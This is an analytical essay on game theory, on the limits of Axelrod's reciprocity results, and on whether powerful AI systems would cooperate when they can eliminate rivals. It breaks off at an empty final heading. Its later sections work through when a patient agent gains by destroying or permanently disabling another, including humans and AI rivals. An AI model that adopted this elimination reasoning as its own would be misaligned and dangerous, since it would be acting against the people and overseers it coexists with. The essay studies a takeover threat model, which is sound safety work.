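# When one player can eliminate another: the limits of reciprocity theory for powerful AI

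## What reciprocity theory shows and what it assumes

Reciprocity theory is a branch of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It deals with self-interested players who cooperate without a government or court above them, because each expects to meet the other again and can punish a betrayal. Social scientists and biologists have applied it to price agreements between firms, symbiosis between species and arms races between states. In its best-known text, *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the American political scientist Robert Axelrod asked when egoists will cooperate without a central authority, and answered with two computer tournaments and a set of proofs.

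Some writers on artificial intelligence argue from this work that AI systems far more capable than people would also find that cooperating benefits them, and would leave others largely in peace. Whether that follows depends on what Axelrod and other game theorists established, and under which conditions.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Nearly all of the theory rests on one small game, the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with its structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early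 parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither confesses than if both do.

Without the story, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Axelrod's payoffs, in points, are these, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
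|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3, R = 3 | S = 0, T = 5 |
| **Defect** | T = 5, S = 0 | P = 1, P = 1 |

T is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the sucker's payoff. Any game with T > R > P > S has the same structure. Axelrod adds that R must exceed the average of T and S (here 3 against 2.5), so that players cannot escape the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other.

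Defecting earns a player 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Since defecting is better in both cases for both players, they both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Repeating the game a known number of times does not lead perfectly rational players to cooperate. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, because there is no later round to influence. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens earlier, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and so on back to the first.

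The model assumes very little about its players. The two need not measure their payoffs in the same units, and neither has to be rational or even conscious; Axelrod applies the model to bacteria. This generality is a large part of why anyone would think of extending the results to machines.

### What the future is worth

Cooperation becomes possible when the players do not know which round will be their last. Axelrod writes w for the weight of the next round relative to the present one, a number between 0 and 1. (Economists call it the discount factor and write it as delta.) It is below 1 because players may care less about later payoffs and because there is always some chance that they will not meet again. A steady payoff of 1 point per round is worth 1 + w + w² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − w). At w = 0.9 this is 10 points, so unbroken mutual cooperation, which pays 3 points per round, is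 worth 30. The influence of later rounds on present choices is called the shadow of the future.

How long must the shadow be? Take a player facing permanent retaliation, the strictest trigger strategy: cooperate until the other defects once, then defect for ever. Cooperating throughout against it yields R/(1 − w). Defecting now yields T once, after which the best available reply to endless defection is more defection, worth P in every later round. So cooperation holds if

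R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and collecting the terms in w gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. We only need to check a defection in the first round, because the players face the same future in every later round if both have cooperated so far.

Tit for tat is a milder form of reciprocity, and it needs a higher w to sustain cooperation. It cooperates in the first round and then repeats whatever the other player did in the previous round. Because it punishes a defection only once, an opponent can also defect, cooperate while being punished, and then defect again. This alternation gives the opponent T, S, T, S and so on, worth (T + wS)/(1 − w²). For cooperation to do at least as well, w must also reach (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 here. The totals below show the gap between the two thresholds.

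| w | Cooperate throughout | Defect throughout | Alternate against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 2/3 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

At w = 0.6, permanent retaliation is enough to keep a calculating opponent cooperating but tit for tat is not, so harsher punishment can make up for a shorter future. Axelrod (2000) points out in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* that no strategy can sustain cooperation at a lower w than permanent retaliation can. At these payoffs, 0.5 is therefore the lowest w at which self-interested players can sustain cooperation.

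### The tournaments

The thresholds don't determine which strategies would do well against a mix of opponents. To find out, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs. He received fourteen and added a fifteenth that chose at random. Each program played every other, and a copy of itself, for 200 rounds. Two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each, and two that never cooperated would score 200 each. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted the simplest entry, tit for tat, which won with an average score of 504.

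The top eight programs were all "nice", which Axelrod defined as never being the first to defect, except possibly in the last few rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. A program called JOSS shows why. It played tit for tat, except that it defected after one in ten of the other player's cooperative moves. Against tit for tat, its first unprovoked defection, in the sixth round, set off alternating reprisals, and its second, in round 25, locked both programs into mutual defection for the rest of the match. JOSS finished with 241 points and tit for tat with 236, both far below the nice programs' averages.

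The second tournament drew 62 entries from six countries, all from people who had received Axelrod's analysis of the first. Each round now had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, equivalent to a w of 0.99654, so nobody could plan a safe betrayal for the end. Tit for tat won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice and fourteen of the bottom fifteen were not. These conditions strongly favoured cooperation, because the future counted for almost as much as the present, far above the threshold of 2/3.

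The results also depended on which other programs had entered. A more lenient program, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament had anyone submitted it. When the biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, it came twenty-fourth, because some new entrants had designed programs to exploit such leniency. Tit for tat depended less on the field. When Axelrod recalculated the second tournament with six different weightings of the entrants, it won five times and came second once. Permanent retaliation did badly, finishing seventh of 14 in the first tournament and fifty-second of 62 in the second, where it ranked lowest of the 39 nice entries. It could not announce its threat beforehand, and a single exploratory defection by an opponent left both sides with low scores. The strategy that can support cooperation under the worst conditions may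 therefore be a poor choice against opponents who are still experimenting.

Finally, Axelrod extended the second tournament into a simulated ecology. He multiplied each program's share of the population by its average score to get its share in the next generation, and repeated this 1,000 times. By the fiftieth generation, the bottom third of the entries had almost disappeared. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, spread for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. Then those programs died out, and HARRINGTON was extinct by the end. By then, tit for tat was the most common program and the fastest growing.

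These runs are the closest the book comes to showing agents "evolving" towards cooperation, and people often cite them in that sense. But Axelrod calls the process ecological rather than evolutionary, because no new strategies entered after the start. Programs died out between generations because of low scores, and no program had a move that could remove its opponent during a game.

### Possible, but not inevitable

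A tournament tests particular programs, whereas the folk theorem, so called because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it, covers every possible strategy. A player's security level is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma this is P, here 1 point per round, since a player who always defects never receives less. For any pair of average payoffs that the two players could produce between them and that gives each more than its security level, some pair of strategies in equilibrium delivers those averages if w is close enough to 1. The players follow the arrangement, and if one departs from it, the other holds that player down to the security level from then on. The other player can do this only if it is still in the game.

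Mutual cooperation at 3 points each meets the test, but so do many other arrangements, and patient, self-interested players can sustain even lasting exploitation. If player A defects in every third round while player B always cooperates, A averages about 3.7 points per round and B averages 2. When w is 0.9 and the penalty for any departure from this pattern is permanent defection, B does best to keep cooperating. B's temptation to defect is strongest in the round just before A's next defection, but even then B can expect about 20 points from continuing to cooperate and only 14 from defecting.

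Universal defection is also stable. If the other player will defect in every round regardless, a player can do no better than defect too, whatever the value of w. Axelrod proves that a population of constant defectors can resist any newcomer who arrives alone. Cooperation can get started when newcomers arrive in clusters. At w = 0.9, two constant defectors earn 10 points each from their whole interaction. A tit-for-tat player earns 9 from a defector, having lost the first round, but 30 from another tit-for-tat player. If p is the share of its interactions that are with other tit-for-tat players, it does better than the defectors when 30p + 9(1 − p) exceeds 10, which happens when p is above 1/21, or roughly 5 per cent.

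Axelrod emphasizes that the reverse does not hold. If a nice strategy can resist a lone invader, it can also resist a cluster, so cooperation has some advantage once it is in place. This gives some support for optimism, but it does not guarantee that cooperation will take hold. The cooperative newcomers must exist, they must meet one another often enough, and w must be high.

### What Axelrod ruled out

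Axelrod set four limits on the game before he derived these results. They take up about a page of his first chapter, and popular accounts of tit for tat tend to leave them out.

1. The players have no mechanism for making enforceable threats or commitments.
2. Neither can be sure what the other will do on a given move. Axelrod also excludes reliable reputations, such as a player might gain from watching the other deal with third parties.
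3. Neither can eliminate the other or run away from the interaction, so each keeps the ability to cooperate or defect on every move.
4. Neither can change the other's payoffs.

Axelrod made these exclusions because other theorists had proposed resolving the dilemma by adding something to it, and he wanted to study cases where no such remedy is available. The first two exclusions do seem to remove remedies. If both players could bind themselves to cooperate if the other did too, they could cooperate even in a single round. Game theorists later formalized a version of this idea as program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's and neither gains by submitting a different one.

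The ban on changing payoffs also matters, because the payoffs already include whatever concern a player has for the other. An AI system that cared enough about people's welfare would therefore have different payoffs, and its good behaviour would not result from reciprocity. With those payoffs, the game would quite possibly no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

Of the listed remedies, elimination fits least well, because it ends the dilemma only for the survivor. Axelrod's examples suggest how much cooperation depends on neither player being eliminated. When a manufacturer begins to fail, even its best customers start finding reasons not to pay, since they no longer expect to need it. Pompey's allies, on Caesar's account, deserted him once they thought his prospects hopeless. In both cases the expectation that a partner would soon be gone lowered w and ended the cooperation, but something else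 was causing the partner's downfall. A player who can eliminate its partner by its own move faces a different calculation. In a note to his eighth chapter, Axelrod acknowledges that he left such cases aside, listing games whose ending depends on the players' earlier behavior as one of the possibilities that "await examination".

Axelrod's most famous historical case is consistent with this, even though it involved armed enemies at war. In the trenches of the First World War, soldiers on opposing sides often refrained from shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. French troops in one quiet sector fired two shots for each one they received, but never fired first. The sociologist Tony Ashworth, whom Axelrod cites, estimated that this kind of restraint occurred in about a third of all trench tours by British divisions. The players in this game were small units rather than individual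 soldiers. A rifleman could kill a man opposite without removing that man's unit, and the same units faced each other for long periods.

### From the tournaments to AI

J. Storrs Hall, an American computer scientist, makes the fullest case for extending the argument to AI in *Ethics for Machines* (2000). He argues that human moral codes evolved because they helped groups through situations such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which the best choice for each individual is bad for all. He expects AI systems to develop consciences for the same reason if people leave them to evolve, but only slowly, after many societies of AIs had exhausted themselves fighting and died off. He therefore proposes building in a conscience from the start. He also sees a shortcut, since any AI as intelligent as people "should be able to grasp the same logic".

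*The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a later chapter from Hall's book *Beyond AI*, cites Axelrod's tournaments as evidence that cooperators can prosper in a world of autonomous agents who recognise one another. Hall adds that superintelligent systems could understand this at least as well as people do, and that if their environment were the same as ours, they would eventually evolve a similar morality. He thinks their position is better in some respects, because an AI has no natural lifespan and so has an unlimited future in which others may find out what it did. His talk *Ethics for Machines* makes a related argument. It lists self-interest, a capacity for guaranteed trustworthiness and a long planning horizon among the traits that evolving AIs would keep, and predicts that they would be morally superior to people within fifty years.

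The same reasoning appears in essays on LessWrong, an internet forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. *Morality as Cooperation Part I* assumes that people cannot fully control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, and looks for a stable game-theoretic equilibrium instead. *Morality as Cooperation Part II* assumes that the payoffs between agents resemble those of the prisoner's dilemma. It argues that agents that consistently cooperate with one another will gain more over time, and that this holds even if their goals differ, because money, power and computing resources are useful for almost any goal.

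Hall's case is informal. He offers no mathematical model of AI systems, and he writes of conscience and morality where the question for a rival or a weaker party is whether it will be attacked. Restated with that question in view, the inference is as follows:

1. Self-interested agents in simulations, under selection for high scores, come to reciprocate.
2. Advanced AI systems will face the same conditions as those agents, or will reason from them.
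3. Therefore advanced AI systems will settle on minimal aggression: they will not attack first, and will use force only in reply to an attack.

The first premise fairly describes what happened in Axelrod's runs if we read "come to" as "can come to". Axelrod describes a simulation as a kind of existence proof, which shows that a result is possible under certain assumptions. It cannot show how often the result would occur under other assumptions.

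Most of the difficulty lies in the second premise, which combines two claims that need separate support. For AI systems to "face" the conditions, there must be a population of them, under selection for long enough, with no member able to end the process by defeating all the others. In Hall's own version, most AI societies perish along the way, which offers little reassurance to people living alongside one. If AI systems "reason from" the conditions instead, they could come to reciprocate sooner, but this claim is less secure. A system that can follow Axelrod's proofs can also identify their assumptions and check whether they hold in its own situation. If they do not, understanding the theory gives the system no reason to reciprocate.

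Hall concedes that differences in ability among AIs could be much larger than those among humans, and more closely tied to an early lead in acquiring resources, and that this "could negate the evolutionary pressure to reciprocal altruism". But the conditions could fail in other ways too. A powerful AI system might be able to destroy a rival or disable it for good. It might know a rival's next move by reading the rival's code, or bind itself to a threat by rewriting its own code. Each of these abilities would break one of Axelrod's first three stipulations, but their effects on cooperation may differ, since certainty and commitment can help it as well as harm it. Copying raises a problem that Axelrod's list does not cover. If a system can run as a thousand instances, it is not obvious who the players are, or what it would mean to punish one of them.

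## Elimination as a move in the game

A player that can destroy or disable a rival has a third move besides cooperating and defecting. This move, elimination, permanently removes the rival's ability to make choices that affect the attacker's payoff. The removal is permanent if the eliminated player cannot reverse it and nobody outside the attacker's control will. The attacker stays in the game and receives the lone payoff, L, in every round from then on.

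### What counts as elimination

Several other events also stop a player from retaliating, or leave it much worse off, and they are easy to confuse with elimination.

| | Does a player's move cause it? | Can the affected player act against the other later? | Does the other player keep earning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Yes | Never | Yes, L per round |
| Chance ending | No | No | No, the game ends for both |
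| Partner leaves | Yes, the leaver's own | Not in this game | Only from other sources |
| Temporary disablement | Yes | After recovering | Yes |
| Exploitation | Yes | In every round | Yes |
| One-shot game | No | No | No |

Axelrod's w already accounts for chance endings, as when a player moves away, dies or goes bankrupt. Lowering w is not enough to represent the risk of destruction, because it reduces the future that both players can expect, whereas an attacker that eliminates its partner keeps its own future. Elimination differs from a one-shot game for the same reason, since players in a one-shot game have no retaliation to fear but also no later rounds to gain from.

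A partner who leaves the game stops punishing, as an eliminated one does, but it chooses when to leave and can still act elsewhere. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) examines repeated games in which the players' actions determine whether the game ends permanently. It argues that without strong assumptions about how exit works, we can conclude little from theory about whether a long-lived player will build a reputation.

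Under exploitation the victim stays, so its threat to defect for ever can still limit how often the exploiter defects.

Some cases, such as bankruptcy, are harder to classify. A firm that goes bankrupt in a recession has met a chance ending, but if a rival's price war bankrupts it and its owners cannot come back, the rival has eliminated it. The rival may still gain little. *Duopoly with Both Ruin and Entry* (Rosenthal and Spady, 1989) models two firms in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where a new entrant immediately replaces any ruined firm. In this model, trying to ruin a competitor is not necessarily attractive, because the newcomer may be a worse opponent to face.

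A conqueror eliminates a state if nobody can act in that state's name afterwards. If the inhabitants can still strike, hide resources or rebel, the conqueror still faces a player, though a weaker one. *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) describes the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a near-permanent case of elimination, because they curtailed Japan's ability to project military power for a long time. It classes the destruction of Iraq's military capacity in 1991 as temporary. Under the stricter definition used here, it is doubtful that even Japan was eliminated, since the state survived and rebuilt its industry.

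Deleting an AI system eliminates it if no copy survives elsewhere. An attacker can also eliminate a system without destroying it, by keeping the only copy of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and never running them. This counts as elimination because the attacker alone decides whether the system ever acts again. If an independent party holds another copy and would restart it, the attacker has only disabled the system temporarily.

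A human population could likewise be alive, and even comfortable, after being eliminated as a player. It is eliminated when nothing people do, including withholding work or sabotaging equipment, can still affect whoever is in control. Those in control may then treat people well out of concern for them or for some other reason, but not out of fear of losing their cooperation.

### Why the threat of punishment fails

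Suppose that B plays permanent retaliation, that w is 0.9, and that A is considering ending cooperation. If A merely defects, B is still there in the next round and can choose how to respond. If B forgave the defection completely, A would get 5 points and then 3 in every later round, for a total of 32. If B retaliates forever, A gets 5 and then 1 per round, for a total of 14. B's choice therefore makes a difference of 18 points to A, and the prospect of losing those points deters A.

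Now suppose that A eliminates B instead.

1. A makes its move, and B can no longer act.
2. The next round begins. B's strategy calls for defection, but there is no B to carry it out.
3. A receives L in this round and in every later one, and nothing in B's strategy affects the size of L.
4. Looking ahead from before the attack, A therefore expects the same total whether B planned to retaliate for ever, once or not at all.

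The 18-point gap has shrunk to zero, and a harsher threat would not widen it again, because B cannot retaliate after A eliminates it. This holds even if the threat is credible, in that B fully intends to retaliate and A does not doubt that intention.

Anything that deters A must therefore affect A before or during the attack, or come from someone else, such as outsiders who punish aggression. Caro-Burnett and his co-authors model the first possibility with two states that compete for a resource worth R in each period. Both states choose how much to spend on arms, and each one's chance of winning a war equals its share of the total spending. They can then divide the resource in proportion to their spending or fight over it, which destroys part of it. In some periods, chosen at random, the winner of a war can also pay a fixed cost to eliminate the loser and take the whole resource from then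 on.

Caro-Burnett and colleagues adapt permanent retaliation to this setting but have to make an exception. If a state refuses to settle and then eliminates its rival, "this deviation cannot be punished". Only the war's destruction, the cost of elimination and the rival's arms deter the attacker, which faces all three in the period of the attack.

### Absorbing states and the folk theorem

Game theorists describe such situations as stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In a stochastic game, payoffs depend on a state that the players' actions can change. The ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma has only one state. If each player can eliminate the other, there are four: both players remain, only A remains, only B remains, or neither remains. The last three are absorbing states, meaning once the game enters one, it never leaves. Kohlberg (1974), in *Repeated Games with Absorbing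 States*, uses the term for payoffs that, once reached, fix all future payoffs.

*The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) points out that any one-shot game can also be described as the first period of a stochastic game with two states, one of them absorbing. In that game, play enters the absorbing state whatever the players do. When one player can eliminate another, play enters it only if someone attacks, so the players' choices determine whether they have a repeated game.

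Dutta's *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (1995) shows that very patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes in many stochastic games, much as they can in purely repeated ones. The result assumes that, as w approaches 1, the average payoffs the players can jointly produce and each player's security level approach limits that are the same for every starting state. Early events then have little effect on what is possible in the distant future.

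Fudenberg and Yamamoto guarantee this with a condition they call irreducibility, under which no single player can prevent the game from eventually moving from any state to any other. Players may still greatly influence the state. In one example they cite, each firm's know-how tends to grow when it makes a sale and to fade through "organizational forgetting", and a firm that falls behind can catch up.

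The assumption matters because patient players in these theorems reward and punish each other through later payoffs. If one act could permanently change which payoffs are available, some of those rewards and punishments might become impossible. Yamamoto (2014), in *Stochastic Games with Hidden States*, makes this connection explicit in a related setting where players cannot observe the state directly. Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2011) also study games where the limiting equilibrium payoffs do not depend on the starting state.

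A small example shows how elimination violates the assumption. Suppose each player can eliminate the other with certainty in one move, an eliminated player gets 0 per round, and both are eliminated if they attack at once. For very patient players, the long-run average payoffs per round are as follows:

| Starting state | Possible averages for A and B | A's security level | B's security level |
|---|---|---|---|
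| Both present, no elimination move | Any mix of the four usual outcomes | 1 | 1 |
| Both present, elimination possible | The same, plus L and 0, 0 and L, or 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A left | L and 0 | L | 0 |
| Only B left | 0 and L | 0 | L |

Once elimination is possible, both the possible payoffs and the security levels (the payoffs players can guarantee themselves) depend on the starting state, which violates Dutta's assumption. While both players are present, they can still cooperate for 3 points each, but A cannot guarantee itself any points. Cooperation is impossible once only A is left, and A is then guaranteed L.

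The weaker party's security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself, also falls from 1 to 0. Constant defection secures 1 point per round in the ordinary game, but it doesn't protect against elimination.

Cooperation may still be possible when the assumption of Dutta's theorem fails. But the theorem no longer applies, so we need another argument to establish what the players will do.

### Games with ruin

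Mathematicians studied such games before Axelrod's tournaments. In *On Games of Survival*, Milnor and Shapley (1956) analyzed two players with limited resources who play a zero-sum game until one is ruined. They proved that optimal strategies exist and that the solution measures the value of resources in terms of the chance of survival. But in a zero-sum game each player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate, and we can learn little from the result about whether the risk of ruin destroys cooperation. Rubinstein and Rosenthal (1984) also studied ruin in *Repeated two-player games with ruin*, and economists have since applied the idea to firms that collude on prices or output.

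In the usual account of collusion, firms punish a cheat by returning permanently to ordinary competition. Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda (2015) show that this punishment can fail when firms can go bankrupt. At the output levels of ordinary competition, one firm may do better by expanding production to ruin the other, so the firms cannot rely on competition continuing. Their modified folk theorem covers only output levels at which no firm can bankrupt another without going bankrupt itself.

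In the model in Wiseman's *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (2017), a firm's chance of surviving a price war depends on its financial strength, which changes at random over time. Under some conditions, including that no new firms can enter, Wiseman proves what he calls an anti-folk theorem, which states that when the firms are patient, every equilibrium begins with a price war that lasts until at most one firm remains. Under those conditions, the theorem rules out collusion as an equilibrium, which is a much stronger result than showing that a standard proof of cooperation no longer works. Wiseman also finds that the possibility of entry can make collusion easier.

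### When elimination is uncertain or reversible

One objection is that elimination is rarely complete or certain, since attacks fail and defeated enemies recover. The threat of retaliation then has some deterrent effect, because B can carry it out whenever the attack fails. A trigger strategy therefore deters unreliable attacks better than reliable ones. In the earlier example, A lost 18 points to permanent retaliation. A's expected loss falls to 9 points if the attack has an even chance of success, and to 1.8 if it succeeds nine times in ten.

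A low chance of success protects B much less if A can keep trying. An attack that works one time in ten, repeated every round, has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding by the twentieth. *Oligopolistic equilibrium and financial constraints* describes the same effect among firms, where monopoly is almost sure in the long run if the weaker firm has some chance of bankruptcy in every period.

B's security level falls accordingly. Suppose that A attacks in every round with a 10 per cent chance of success, and that B earns 1 point in each round it survives and 0 afterwards. If each round counts w times as much as the one before, B's weighted average is 0.53 at w = 0.9 and 0.09 at w = 0.99. As w approaches 1, the average approaches zero, as it would if the attack always worked.

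Caro-Burnett and colleagues model states that don't know when they will be able to eliminate a rival. The chance may come only rarely, and a state that goes to war may itself be eliminated. Even so, they prove that if elimination is permanent, sufficiently patient states cannot sustain lasting cooperation. Such states can cooperate until the chance comes, because a destructive war before then would settle nothing, but they fight once it does. Extremely patient states each expect a payoff of only R/4 per period, compared with R/2 under lasting disarmed peace. Arms spending before the decisive war accounts for the difference.

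Two states following this equilibrium would look exactly like reciprocators until one had an opportunity to eliminate the other. A long peace between parties who have never been able to eliminate each other is therefore weak evidence about what they would do if they could.

Elimination may also take several steps, and B can retaliate while it still has the means. A trigger strategy can then deter the early steps, provided B recognises them as steps toward its elimination. The strategy becomes less effective as B weakens, and it cannot deter the last step. Partial damage can also lead to more aggression. In Rosenthal and Spady's model, firms close to ruin have little to lose by playing aggressively, which makes them attractive targets for aggression.

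The chance that the loser recovers changes the conclusions more than uncertainty does. Caro-Burnett and colleagues also consider a version in which the loser may return in each later period. Leaving aside the cost of the war, permanent sole control of the resource is worth 9R to the winner at w = 0.9 and 99R at w = 0.99. If the loser has a 10 per cent chance of returning in each period, these values fall to 4.7R and 9.1R. The value never exceeds 10R, however patient the winner is. In this version, lasting cooperation is sometimes possible even between very patient states, though they often need to stay armed to maintain it.

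If the loser is certain to return eventually, the starting state also stops mattering to very patient players, since they can wait until both sides are present again. Dutta's assumption can then hold. But the return must not depend on the winner's consent. Fudenberg and Yamamoto's condition concerns what a single player can prevent, so an attacker who holds the only copy of a rival's weights violates it even if the attacker might one day choose to run them.

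The model fixes the chance that an eliminated player returns, but actual winners can usually reduce it and have an obvious reason to. Caro-Burnett and colleagues give Napoleon's exile to Elba in 1814 as an example of temporary elimination, because he was back in power within a year. After defeating him again, his enemies sent him to Saint Helena, a remote island in the South Atlantic, and kept him there until he died.

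## When a longer future makes attack more attractive

A winner that permanently eliminates its rival bears the losses of war once and receives the lone payoff, L, in every later round. Such an attack is therefore more attractive to players who care more about the future. A longer shadow of the future, which supports cooperation in Axelrod's game, can encourage attack when elimination is possible.

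### A patient attacker

Suppose that A and B have been cooperating for 3 points each per round, and that A is considering an attack on these terms:

- The attack costs A 10 points, and A earns nothing else in that round.
- With probability 0.8 the attack eliminates B, and A then receives L = 5 in every later round.
- With probability 0.2 the attack fails. B retaliates for ever, and A receives 1 point in every later round.

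After the attack, A expects 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 points per round. The attack is worth −10 + 4.2w/(1 − w) in total, while unbroken cooperation is worth 3/(1 − w). The table compares these totals with the total for an ordinary defection that B punishes forever. The last column recalculates the attack's total with a lone payoff of 2.

| w | Cooperate | Defect | Attack, L = 5 | Attack, L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
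| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | −5.8 | −8.2 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | 6.8 | −2.8 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 27.8 | 6.2 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 24 | 69.8 | 24.2 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 104 | 405.8 | 168.2 |

With L = 5, attacking is much worse than cooperating at w = 0.5 and slightly worse at 0.9, but better at 0.95. It becomes better once w exceeds 13/14.2, or about 0.915. Cooperation is therefore stable only when w is between 0.5 and 0.915, where permanent retaliation deters both defection and attack. Below that range, no strategy can deter defection. Above it, permanent retaliation still deters defection by a wide margin, but A does better by attacking. In Axelrod's second tournament w was 0.99654, at which cooperation would yield about 867 points and this attack about 1,200.

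A also has no reason to wait. It faces the same choice every round, so if attacking is better than cooperating, delay only postpones the gain.

To see what drives the result, write C for the cost of the attack and M for the average payoff per round that A can expect afterwards, here 4.2. Attack pays when

w > (R + C)/(M + C).

If M is no greater than R, the right-hand side is at least 1 and no value of w satisfies the condition. If M is greater than R, some value of w below 1 always satisfies it, and the cost of the attack determines only how patient A must be to prefer attacking. To deter A, the attack would have to cost about 20 points at w = 0.95 and about 116 at w = 0.99. No fixed cost is high enough to deter every patient player. More patient players will also attack with a lower chance of success. With the cost back at 10, A needs a 67 per cent chance at w = 0.95 but only 53 per cent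 at w = 0.99.

With L = 2, A can expect only 1.8 points per round after an attack, less than the 3 it gets from cooperating, so attacking is never worthwhile, however patient A is. With a success rate of 0.8, attacking can be worthwhile only if L is above 3.5.

Whether a longer future makes attack more attractive therefore depends on the lone payoff, L. We can't calculate L from T, R, P and S, because those are payoffs for rounds in which the other player is present. L is likely to be high if the players are dividing land or another resource that would exist without them, since the survivor gets the other's share. It may be lower than R if much of what each player earns comes from trade with the other.

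This weakens Hall's argument that an unlimited future would make AI systems behave better. The argument holds if the system would be worse off alone. If it would be better off alone and could eliminate its rivals, a longer horizon would give it more reason to attack.

### War between equals

Economists who study war reached the same conclusion by asking why states fight. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both should prefer to divide it in proportion to their chances of winning. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) shows that war can still be an equilibrium when neither side is mistaken about anything. It doesn't require the sides to misjudge each other's strength, which is a common explanation for war. In the paper's model, a side that does better than its opponent today can expect to do better tomorrow as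 well, so the rewards of winning compound. A side that settles has to share what is available now and give up its chance of a permanent advantage, so war becomes more likely as the future matters more to the two sides.

Their model has a finite number of periods, but McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, analyse a version with no fixed end and derive an exact condition for peace. In every round, two sides compete for a prize worth V. They spend e1 and e2 on arms whether or not they fight, because nobody can enforce a promise to disarm. Then they either divide the prize or fight over it. A fight destroys part of the prize and leaves a share f for the winner, who also takes the whole of V in every later round and no longer needs arms. The loser gets nothing from then on.

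The two sides can settle if peace leaves them more to share than war does. Take the current round's arms as already paid for.

1. If they fight, they can expect fV + wV/(1 − w) between them.
2. If they stay at peace, they keep all of V now but must pay for arms again in every later round. Between them they can expect V + w(V − e1 − e2)/(1 − w).
3. Peace is worth at least as much as war when the second total is no smaller than the first. The later prizes cancel, which leaves V(1 − f) ≥ w(e1 + e2)/(1 − w).

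Dividing by 1 − f gives the settlement condition:

V ≥ w(e1 + e2)/((1 − w)(1 − f)).

War destroys V(1 − f) once, while peace requires arms spending of e1 + e2 in every later round. As w rises, total spending on future arms grows until it exceeds the damage from a war.

Suppose V = 100, f = 0.6 and each side spends 10 on arms, so a war would destroy 40 points and peace uses up 20 points per round. The condition then holds only up to w = 2/3. The next table gives the value of war and of peace to one side, assuming each side has an even chance of winning a war. The last column shows the smallest share of the prize either side would accept each round instead of fighting.

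| w | Share equally | Fight | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 80 | 45 |
| 2/3 | 130 | 130 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 410 | 480 | 57 |

At w = 0.9 each side would insist on at least 57 of the 100 points, so no division can satisfy both.

The two sides in this example are identical. In most earlier models of war as a commitment problem (a situation in which one side will later have reason to break a bargain that would benefit both), one side's power is declining and the other cannot compensate it enough to keep the peace. McBride and Skaperdas do not assume such a decline, and they put no limit on what one side may pay the other. The chances of winning affect how the sides would divide the prize but not whether they can agree on a division.

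In this model, the only advantage of war is that it ends spending on arms. In peace, each side earns 40 points per round after spending 10 on arms. After a war, each side has an even chance of holding the whole prize, so it can expect 50 points per round. If the two sides had to spend nothing on arms, they could settle at any w.

In practice, states choose how much to arm. When McBride and Skaperdas let each side do so in their model, both spend more as w rises, because winning is worth more. If war destroys half the prize, raising w from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles spending on arms. The extra spending makes peace harder to sustain. With f = 0.6, and each side's chance of winning equal to its share of total arms, peace is possible only if w is no higher than about 0.39.

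The result also holds when no single war is decisive. In *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, McBride and Skaperdas (2005) describe a contest with five positions, numbered 0 to 4, in which side A's probability of winning the next battle is its position divided by four. Each victory moves A up one place and each defeat moves it down one, until one side has won completely. If the sides start level and fight to the end, winning the first battle raises A's chance of complete victory from 50 to 87.5 per cent, which is the compounding that Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe.

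McBride and Skaperdas suggest that the argument helps explain why some wars last so long. By the time the First World War had settled into the trenches, the governments had learned a great deal about each other's strength and the losses that continuing would bring, but they fought on. Civil wars since 1945 have lasted more than seven years on average, long enough for both sides to correct their early misjudgements. These cases suggest that misinformation does not fully explain war, although they do not show that the prospect of long-term dominance explains the rest. Axelrod's example of restraint between small units in the trenches also comes from the First World War, but those units, unlike their governments, could not hope for lasting supremacy.

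### A laboratory test

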